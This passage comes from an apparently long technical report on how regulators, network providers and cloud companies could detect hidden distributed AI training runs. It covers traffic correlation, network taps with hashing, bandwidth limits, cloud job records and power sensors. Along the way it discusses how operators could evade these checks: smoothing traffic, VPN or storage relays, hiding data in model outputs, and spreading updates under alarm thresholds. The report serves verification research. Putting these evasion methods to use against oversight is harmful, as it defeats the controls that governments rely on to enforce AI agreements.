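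BotGrep also can't tell a botnet from a file-sharing network. Nagaraja and colleagues suggest checking whether some members send spam or attack other computers. Training sites do neither, so investigators would need other evidence, such as purchases of AI chips.

Shared contacts are a better clue when sites never contact each other directly. *PeerHunter* (2017) links two machines if they share enough contacts and have some traffic with the same protocol and average packet sizes. This could link all the sites in a run that uses an obscure rented server, but it wouldn't help if the run uses a service as popular as Cloudflare.

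Looking for regular connections can narrow the search for training sites. Hijacked computers often check in with a control server on a schedule, which security researchers call beaconing. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* (2014) describes a detector that measures the intervals between a machine's connections to one domain and compares them with a perfectly regular schedule. The detector tolerates some variation, but the paper calls completely random timing an open problem. *BAYWATCH*, by Hu, Jang and colleagues, adds that detecting beacons requires analyzing connections over long periods. A similar detector might flag training sites that contact a relay every round, but also much ordinary software.

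### Matching timing and volume at two places

The simplest kind of flow correlation takes two lists of byte or packet counts, *x* and *y*, and calculates the Pearson correlation between them:

*r = Σ (xₜ − x̄)(yₜ − ȳ) / √(Σ (xₜ − x̄)² × Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²)*

This works like the autocorrelation used to find a single site's period, but compares two different lines.

Long runs make the comparison much more reliable. Suppose training causes a tenth of the variance in each line's one-minute counts, and the rest is random. Two sites that send their bursts together would then have an *r* of about 0.10. Unrelated lines typically have an *r* of about 0.026 by chance over a day but only 0.01 over a week, so after a week the training sites' *r* is ten times the typical chance value.

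Researchers usually test traffic linking on Tor because it passes each connection through several relays to hide who is contacting whom. An observer who sees traffic entering and leaving Tor has to work out which streams belong together. *DeepCorr* (Nasr, Bahramali and Houmansadr, 2018) trained a neural network to do this from packet sizes and timings. With only 300 packets per connection, the network found about 80% of the true pairs while wrongly matching one in 1,000 false ones. Earlier methods found less than 5% at the same rate of false matches.

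Flow records contain much less detail, but they can be enough. In *On the Effectiveness of NetFlow-Based Deanonymization of Tor Onion Services*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) used one-minute packet counts, sampled at one packet in 1,000, to try to locate a website hidden behind Tor. For an hour, they alternated between downloading a file from the site for a minute and pausing for a minute. They then compared this pattern with 12,041 candidate traces, mostly from real Tor traffic. The correct trace had the highest correlation in all 97 trials, and in 93 of them when only one packet in 5,000 was sampled.

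The margin was narrow, though. True matches had correlations as low as 0.72, and false matches had correlations as high as 0.68. The candidates also came from only about 1,200 day-long recordings, so a search through millions of lines could easily turn up a false match above 0.72.

In a separate simulation, Lee and colleagues found that after a week of observation they could pick the target from 10,001 candidates every time, even when their downloads increased the site's normal traffic by only a tenth. This is encouraging for detecting training, which lasts for weeks. But they knew exactly what pattern to look for because they had created it. An investigator would have that advantage only after finding one site and recording its bursts.

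A run that uses VPN relays is the closest equivalent to Tor, because the same data enters and leaves each relay. Two sites that upload to a storage company are less like Tor, because they send different data and an observer can link them only by their shared schedule.

### What happens with 100 million lines?

An investigator who knows none of the sites would have to compare every line with every other. *N* lines form *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 million lines form about 5 × 10¹⁵. Only about 195,000 of those pairs, or one in 26 billion, would link two of the 625 sites in the earlier example.

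This table shows how many false matches to expect. The heavy users are the 230,000 lines left after the volume filter in the previous section.

| Search | Comparisons | False matches at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in a million | At 1 in 100 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of 100 million lines | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 trillion | 5 billion | 50 million |
| Every pair of 230,000 heavy users | 26 billion | 26 million | 26,000 | 260 |
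| One known site against 100 million lines | 100 million | 100,000 | 100 | 1 |
| One known site against 230,000 heavy users | 230,000 | 230 | Probably none | Probably none |

Even the 25,000 connections in the DeepCorr test formed about 625 million false pairs, so an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 625,000 false matches, compared with 20,000 true ones.

Newer research confirms that the rarity of true pairs is a bigger obstacle than computing power. *InstantCoFFEA* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) avoids comparing every pair by retrieving only the most similar candidates. For about 200,000 connections on each side, this took 39 seconds, plus about two minutes to prepare the data. In a simulation of what someone running about 1% of Tor's capacity would see in ten minutes, there were 13,889 connections on one side and 36,300 on the other, with only 352 true pairs among 504 million possible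 ones. The program's score on a measure combining precision and recall, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.96 to 0.53.

Looking for whole groups could overcome much of this problem. If a false match between any two lines has probability *f*, and all the errors are independent, the expected number of false groups in which all *g* lines match one another is:

*C(N, g) × f^(g(g − 1)/2)*

Here *C(N, g)* is the number of ways to choose *g* lines from *N*. With 100 million lines and an error rate of one in 1,000, the formula gives about one false group of six and practically no chance of a false group of seven. A run with 20 sites would stand out clearly, even though trillions of pairs of lines would match by mistake.

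The errors wouldn't be independent. If 100,000 companies start their backups on the hour, they form 5 billion pairs with similar timing, and watching for longer won't separate them. *RECTor* (2025) describes a similar problem in Tor, where unrelated connections to the same website can look much like true matches. An observer could ignore transfers that start on the hour, but a developer could then schedule training rounds for those times too.

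Shared rhythms are common in ordinary networks. *Characterising Dependency in Computer Networks using Spectral Coherence* (2017) found a noticeable shared rhythm in 90 of 500 pairs of connections. One rhythm repeated about every 57 seconds, an interval earlier research had found in devices contacting Dropbox. A blind search would therefore have to combine timing with volume, transfer size and shared partners. Nobody knows how many groups of sites that aren't training AI would match on all four.

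### Starting from one known site

A tip, a chip purchase record or an inspection could reveal one site. An investigator can then compare that site's traffic pattern with those on other lines and check the partners it exchanges traffic with. In the table above, knowing one site reduces the number of comparisons by a factor of 50 million.

Coskun, Dietrich and Memon (2010), in *Friends of An Enemy*, tested this kind of search on a botnet. They started from one known bot and looked for other machines in its local network that had contacted the same outside addresses. To exclude popular addresses, such as Google's, they counted only those that fewer than five local machines had contacted. Their program then spread a suspicion score outward from the known bot, giving higher scores to machines with many contacts in common and lower scores to machines linked to many others.

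The test added real botnet contacts to a day of flow records from a university network with 2,128 active addresses. With 17 bots in the network, the program returned an average of 35 machines, 11 of them bots. Most of the machines it returned were not bots, but checking 35 machines is much easier than checking 2,128.

Hints also helped in the beacon research. *Detection of Early-Stage Enterprise Infection by Mining Large-Scale Log Data* reports that 98.3% of detections were correct in simulated attacks where investigators received clues, such as one known compromised machine. It describes real company records as harder, partly because nobody knew which machines were infected.

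For a training run, the number of steps depends on how the sites exchange updates:

- **Direct ring.** The known site's records reveal its two neighbors, and their records reveal the next two. With 14 sites, reaching the far side takes seven rounds of requests. If each round took a week, the search would last longer than INTELLECT-1's 42-day run. Bandwidth tests between all the sites could reveal the whole group in the first round, but a VPN relay could hide even the neighbors.
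- **Central server.** The known site's records lead to the server, and the server's records lead to every other site. This takes two rounds, unless the sites connect through VPNs.
- **Storage relay.** The known site's records lead to the storage company, which can list every account that reads the same updates.

Once investigators have a list of suspects, monitoring them takes few resources. Lee and colleagues replayed heavy internet traffic through a router released in 2017 and had it monitor 100,000 addresses with one-minute, one-in-1,000 sampling. The router dropped no packets, and its total counts were accurate to within 0.05%.

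An investigator could also test a suspected link between sites. *ActiveFlowMark* (2026) describes how someone who controls a network gateway can vary a connection's speed in a recognizable pattern and look for that pattern elsewhere. In a ring like INTELLECT-1's, slowing one site's exchange would delay all the others. A provider could do this in a few randomly chosen rounds and check whether the other suspected sites' next bursts also came late. This might distinguish training from backups that happen to share a schedule, but it would require legal authority and could alert the developer. It wouldn't work with Decoupled DiLoCo, whose sites don't wait for one another, and probably not with Covenant-72B, which could leave out a late update.

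### Who has enough of the records?

If every site uses a different internet provider, no provider can compare traffic from two sites. The operator of a backbone or exchange can observe more traffic, but may still miss most pairs of sites. In Hong and colleagues' simulation, the operator of the best-placed single network could observe both ends of only 2.9% of Tor connections, and the operator of the Amsterdam exchange could observe both ends of 12.9%.

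Nagaraja and colleagues estimated that the largest backbone operators together would see 60% of the links in a real botnet. When they removed 40% of the links from their test graphs, BotGrep still found more than 90% of the members, because each member had many other links. A training ring lacks these extra links. If an observer saw each link in a 14-site ring with a 60% probability, independently of the others, the observer would have less than a 1% chance of seeing enough links to connect all the sites.

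Storage relays hide the links between sites from internet providers, but one storage company can see them all. In a 20-site run like Covenant-72B, each account reads files from the other 19, which makes 380 reads per round and almost 26,000 a day. The storage company could search for such groups without data from anyone else. Innocent businesses share files too, so the company would need to check what the accounts were doing.

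Even if the sites divided the storage among several companies, each company could see the whole group, unless the sites used VPNs or changed accounts and addresses between companies. For example, if five companies each stored the updates from four sites, all 20 sites would still have to download from all five.

For runs without a shared relay, providers would have to combine their records. Nagaraja and colleagues designed a way for providers to run BotGrep together, using encryption to hide each provider's customer contacts from the others. For 35 providers and 30 million addresses, they estimated that the largest provider would need about 17 million seconds of processor time, or roughly a day on 200 processors. The estimate was for 2010 hardware, so computing power shouldn't be the obstacle now. But their method uses only records of who contacts whom. Matching training sites would probably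 also require traffic volumes and times, which reveal more about customers. Providers in different countries would also need legal permission to take part.

If investigators already know one site, providers need to share less data. An investigator could send each provider the times and sizes of the site's bursts and ask it to report only the lines that match. If the test wrongly matched one line in a million, a provider with a million lines would return about one false match. This would work only if the providers had kept detailed enough records from the same period and the sites sent data in bursts. If the developer had smoothed the traffic, the investigator would have to rely on the site's communication partners, or on interruptions that stopped every site at once.

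## Does monitoring at a known site work better?

A regulator who already knows where the chips are can put equipment on the site's own cables, or ask the company that rents out the chips for its records. The regulator then has to check whether the chips are doing what their operator declared, rather than find them among 100 million internet lines.

False alarms are much easier to manage when monitoring known sites. Suppose 10 of 200 registered sites are secretly training AI models, and a classifier catches 95% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would raise about 11 alarms, and more than 80% of them would be correct. A regulator can also demand explanations from a registered site.

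### Taps on the outside connection

A network tap copies the traffic on a cable without interrupting it. On optical fiber, a simple splitter can do this by diverting part of the light. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya distinguishes taps on the links between a data center and the outside world from taps on the links among the chips inside. Low-communication training between sites has to use the outside links.

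Handing all the copied traffic to a regulator or a rival government would expose customers' conversations and perhaps the model itself. Cankaya therefore proposes handing over only hashes. A hash is a short code computed from a piece of data. The same data always produce the same code, but nobody can work backward from the code to the data. The check would go like this:

1. The operator declares what the chips are doing, such as answering requests with a certain model.
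2. The tap computes a hash for each batch of traffic and sends it to the verifier (whoever is checking the site) with a timestamp.
3. The operator stores the original traffic.
4. The verifier later picks some of the hashes. The operator has to supply the matching traffic to a secure computing cluster, which recomputes the hashes and can rerun the declared work to see whether it gives the same output.

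The verifier never reads the traffic and doesn't need to check all of it. If 0.1% of the records are false, checking 3,200 at random has a 96% chance of finding at least one.

Smoothing or randomizing the timing of updates wouldn't defeat this check. A 2-gigabyte update would leave hashes in the log no matter how slowly it was sent, and the operator would have to explain traffic that no declared work could have produced.

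An operator could still try to hide information in the timing of packets or in unused parts of their headers. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a gateway designed to prevent this. The gateway overwrites the free header fields with random numbers that both sides help generate, and it releases packets on a fixed schedule. It sits where the site has already removed the outer layer of encryption. If the traffic is still encrypted there, the operator stores the keys for later checks. Optical splitters let each side watch what the other's equipment sends, so neither has to trust the other's processors.

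Hashes can leak information if the data are very short. If a message contains one token from a vocabulary of 200,000, the verifier could hash all 200,000 possibilities and see which one matches. Cankaya and colleagues suggest putting at least 10 tokens in each message or hashing about 100 packets together.

The monitoring equipment looks cheap. Cankaya estimates that 256 H100-class chips serving a large model produce 385,000 tokens a second. The usual streaming format wraps each token in about 250 bytes, so those chips would send 0.77 Gb/s, and 200,000 chips would send about 600 Gb/s. Hardware to tap 100 times that much traffic would cost about $885,000, roughly 0.01% of the price of xAI's $9.3 billion Colossus 1 data center. Taps inside the building would cost more. Tapping the links to storage would cost 0.3–0.5% of the data center's total cost, and tapping the links between chips would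 cost 0.2–1.5%. Cankaya thinks only random sampling is practical for the links between chips. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that storing a year of outgoing traffic from 100,000 chips would take at most 1,260 petabytes, or about €22.5 million of hard drives.

The main weakness is that an operator could hide data in the model's answers. Rerunning a model doesn't always give exactly the same output, so the verifier has to tolerate small differences, which an operator could use to encode about 0.1 bits per token. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips working at full capacity could smuggle out 40 Mb/s this way. They treat this mainly as a way to steal a model, but it would also be enough for some low-communication training. An operator who moved half the chips to training would still have about 20 Mb/s, more than the 12.5 Mb/s that a Covenant-72B site uploaded. The design also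 puts no limit on hidden messages coming in. Making the model's output exactly repeatable would remove most of the capacity to hide data in answers, and checking that the declared work accounts for all the chips' time would reveal that half had been moved to training.

Nobody has built the gateway yet, though the separate parts exist and stock exchanges already use similar taps. The design also depends on no other cable or radio link leaving the building, and ensuring this would take cameras and inspections.

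### How low would a bandwidth limit have to be?

A bandwidth limit is simpler because nobody has to store or rerun anything. The chips get a connection that is fast enough to answer requests but too slow to exchange updates.

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimated the traffic for groups of 128 H100 chips, using figures from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Ordinary training would send 812 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second. For low-communication training, they assumed updates 100 times smaller and 100 times less frequent, which gives 13.1 megabytes per second. Answering requests would need only about 85 kilobytes per second. They suggested a limit of 125 kilobytes per second (1 Mb/s) in each direction, which would make the low-communication run about 100 times slower.

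They present this limit as an illustration, and it depends heavily on assumptions about both training and inference. With 500 local steps instead of 100, the same updates would make the run only about 21 times slower, although Sarfi and colleagues' results suggest that synchronizing so rarely with such small updates would harm the model. Inference has also become faster. At Cankaya's rate, 128 chips would produce about 410 kilobytes of tokens per second at 17 bits per token, over three times the limit, so the site would have to compress them. In the usual streaming format, the chips would produce 48 megabytes per second, more than the low-communication training run, so the site would have to send bare tokens over the limited link and add the formatting outside.

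Loading the model is another problem because it would take 75 days at 1 Mb/s. Scher and Thiergart suggest occasionally opening a faster connection, such as once every 48 hours. A developer could use those openings to send updates, but there would be about 28,000 local steps between updates, far more than the 500 or 1,000 in Douillard and colleagues' experiments.

### Testing a limit against DiLoCo

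Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026) tried this on real chips in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, a project supervised by Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk. They connected two machines, each with two Nvidia A100 chips, with a 100 Gb/s cable. A program read the network counters every 15 seconds and raised an alarm if traffic passed 1 megabyte per second, or 2 gigabytes in an hour.

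| Workload | Traffic between the machines |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, two models of 8 and 3.7 billion parameters | 2–3 GB/s, continuously |
| DiLoCo, 8 billion parameters, *H* = 500 | Almost none, with spikes of 0.15–0.20 GB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks of about 700 KB/s |
| Answering in text | About 10 KB/s |

DiLoCo reduced total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but its spikes were still at least 150 times the alarm threshold. Image generation came fairly close to setting off a false alarm, so the threshold couldn't be much lower for a site that generates images.

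The result shows that infrequent synchronization alone isn't enough to evade such a limit. Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested only basic DiLoCo, which they call a naive attempt at evasion, so the result doesn't show that low-communication training in general would fail. At Covenant-72B's compression ratio of 146, an update for the 8-billion-parameter model would shrink from 32 gigabytes to 0.22. If the 500 local steps took at least seven minutes and the developer spread each update over that time, the traffic would stay below both alarm levels. It is unknown whether the model would still train well, but researchers should test this case first.

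The monitoring software also ran on the operator's own machines, and Sarbakysh and Moskvin say an operator could trivially fake its readings. The software could miss short bursts between its 15-second samples, though a device that physically caps the speed wouldn't have that problem. They didn't test reinforcement learning, which is mostly inference, or fine-tuning methods that update only a small share of the weights.

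The limit applied to traffic between machines inside a cluster. A limit on a site's outside connection would have to cover all the chips' requests at once, which would leave more room to hide an update. At Cankaya's rate and in the usual streaming format, even 16 chips would send about 48 Mb/s of answers, more than the 40 Mb/s that Rahman allows for a training site of that size. Monitoring the total volume on that connection would therefore work poorly unless the verifier also controlled the format.

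### Lucid Computing's proposal

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* takes a different approach, aimed at models much larger than today's. Nobody had built the proposed system or tried to defeat it when the company published the proposal. Chips would work in groups of 72, and each group would have just enough memory to run a current frontier model and a limit of 1 Gb/s in each direction. A router would send every request to a random group, so that one group couldn't direct data to another.

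Training takes far more memory than inference. Lucid Computing estimates that a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times its guess for the current frontier, would need 480 terabytes during training. A group's fastest memory holds 13.5 terabytes, so a single copy would have to span about 36 groups. DiLoCo doesn't help because the groups sharing a copy would have to exchange data through the random router at every step. Based on an analysis by Anthropic's Claude, the company estimates that training this way would take at least 350 times the normal computing. That could fall to about 25 times if the operator could choose which groups sit behind which router, so the company wants auditors to shuffle the groups.

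The estimate doesn't cover models small enough to train within one group. Lucid Computing's own assumptions suggest that several groups could train such a model together efficiently, although the company says the router and the limit would prevent this. At 8 bytes per parameter, one group could train a model with about 1.7 trillion parameters. An update to that model, compressed as much as Covenant-72B's, would be 46 gigabytes and would cross the limited link in about six minutes. Random routing also does less harm because every group needs the same averaged update. Reaching all of 100 groups at random would take about five times as many deliveries as sending to each one directly, or roughly half an hour per round. The proposal might therefore deter training of a giant new model while allowing low-communication training of a model well above Covenant-72B's size.

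### What a cloud company can combine

Many developers rent chips instead of buying them. The cloud company that owns the chips knows which customers use AI hardware without having to infer it from traffic, and it can connect a customer's traffic to an identity and a bill.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) lists what such a company can record: the customer's name, payment details and IP addresses, the chips rented and for how long, energy use, traffic between machines, and data sent and received. The paper proposes using these records to catch "compute structuring", which means splitting a training run into jobs that each stay below a legal threshold.

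Their method has two parts. The first compares each job's total computing, computing per second and internal bandwidth with three thresholds. A job above all three counts as training, and a job above one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total computing is set low, at around 10²⁴ operations for a legal limit of 10²⁶, to catch the pieces of a larger run. The second part adds up the computing of a customer's suspicious jobs if they ran one after another, or if they ran in parallel and exchanged more than a set amount of data. If the total is too large, the company or regulator inspects the customer.

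Seferis and Fist report no tests. They argue that the method works if fewer than ten companies can host frontier training, if those companies verify their customers' identities and share reports, and if a developer wants to finish training within about 18 months. They say it could fail if training were decentralized and exchanged almost no data. They consider such a failure unlikely because even a 1,000-fold reduction would leave a lot of traffic, the exchanges would come at regular intervals, and the largest experiments they cite used models with about a billion parameters.

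Those reasons are weaker now. Covenant-72B had 72.7 billion parameters, and timing doesn't have to be regular. Covenant-72B's sites also uploaded about 2,200 times less data than if they had sent 16-bit gradients at every step, because they combined 30 local steps with compression. Seferis and Fist would set the data threshold a "few orders of magnitude" below ordinary training. A threshold 1,000 times lower would miss those uploads but catch the downloads, which were 19 times larger, unless the developer used a server to average and compress them.

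A relay makes detection even harder because the jobs no longer exchange data directly. The cloud company would have to notice that several jobs used the same relay at similar volumes. Even so, it has a much better chance than an internet provider. It already knows that each customer rented powerful chips for months, and it can ask why a supposed inference service has no users.

The small sites in Rahman's scenario would more easily stay below the computing threshold. Reaching 10²⁵ operations with 34 sites takes about 3 × 10²³ per site, less than a third of the example threshold. A site could still exceed one of the other two thresholds, depending on where the company set them.

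### Signals from the chips and the power supply

The cloud method depends on recognizing training, and recent classifiers do this better from hardware readings than anyone has from outside traffic. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used nine readings that Nvidia chips report every second, such as power, temperature and memory use. Their classifier was right 98.2% of the time across nine chip models, but accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads. The method also requires readings that the operator can't falsify.

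An outside sensor removes the need to trust the chip. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. The disguise that was hardest to detect mixed small training updates into ordinary inference. They detected it 48–88% of the time, and at least 98% of the time after adding a rule based on the brief drop in power during an update. But Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip, and somebody would have to install and guard the probes.

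A meter on the whole building's power supply would be easier to install. In Kimpson and colleagues' simulations, it detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs in five minutes by following the rise and fall in power at each training step. An operator could hide a run by varying the amount of work per step, but in small-scale tests this took 93–267% more computing to get an equally good model.

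Power readings have an advantage against low-communication training because smoothing the internet traffic doesn't change the power signal. Each site still trains step by step on its own chips between synchronizations. However, Kimpson and colleagues searched for power cycles of about 0.6 to 3.3 seconds, while a step took roughly 23 seconds in INTELLECT-1 and 40 in Covenant-72B. Their detector would have to search for longer cycles to find those steps, unless shorter cycles within each step were visible.

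### Sites that nobody has registered

All these methods require a known site. Nobody can tap or limit a building's network connection, or meter its power supply, without knowing that the building exists, and a cloud company has no records of chips that somebody else owns.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates two parts of verification, accounting for the use of known AI data centers and checking that nobody has hidden data centers or "large, decentralized collections of AI chips". Taps and sensors mainly help with the first. For hidden sites, Baker and colleagues also look to whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence, whose effectiveness they describe as unclear.

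Their definition of large-scale computing includes chips spread over many locations, but it requires thousands of high-end chips working for months. The 625-site run in Rahman's simulation would have about 10,000 chips and clearly qualify. The 34-site run would have only 544, so their proposals might not cover it, even though it exceeds the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations. They chose a high minimum partly to avoid intrusive checks on smaller users and consumer hardware.

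Scher and Thiergart expect scattered sites to be a serious problem for a treaty. In their example, a government splits 100,000 H100 chips among 20 sites of 5,000. Each site would draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. They consider this too little to reveal a secret data center. About 500 data centers worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts of capacity. Even if splitting the run added 30% to its cost, a government determined to cheat could afford it. The sites in Rahman's scenario have only 16 chips each, about 300 times fewer.

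Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking advanced chips from the factory onward, since fewer than 20 plants make them. If chips were missing from that record, investigators would have a reason to search. By tapping the traffic at any registered site that took part in the training run, they could find out which IP addresses to start with.
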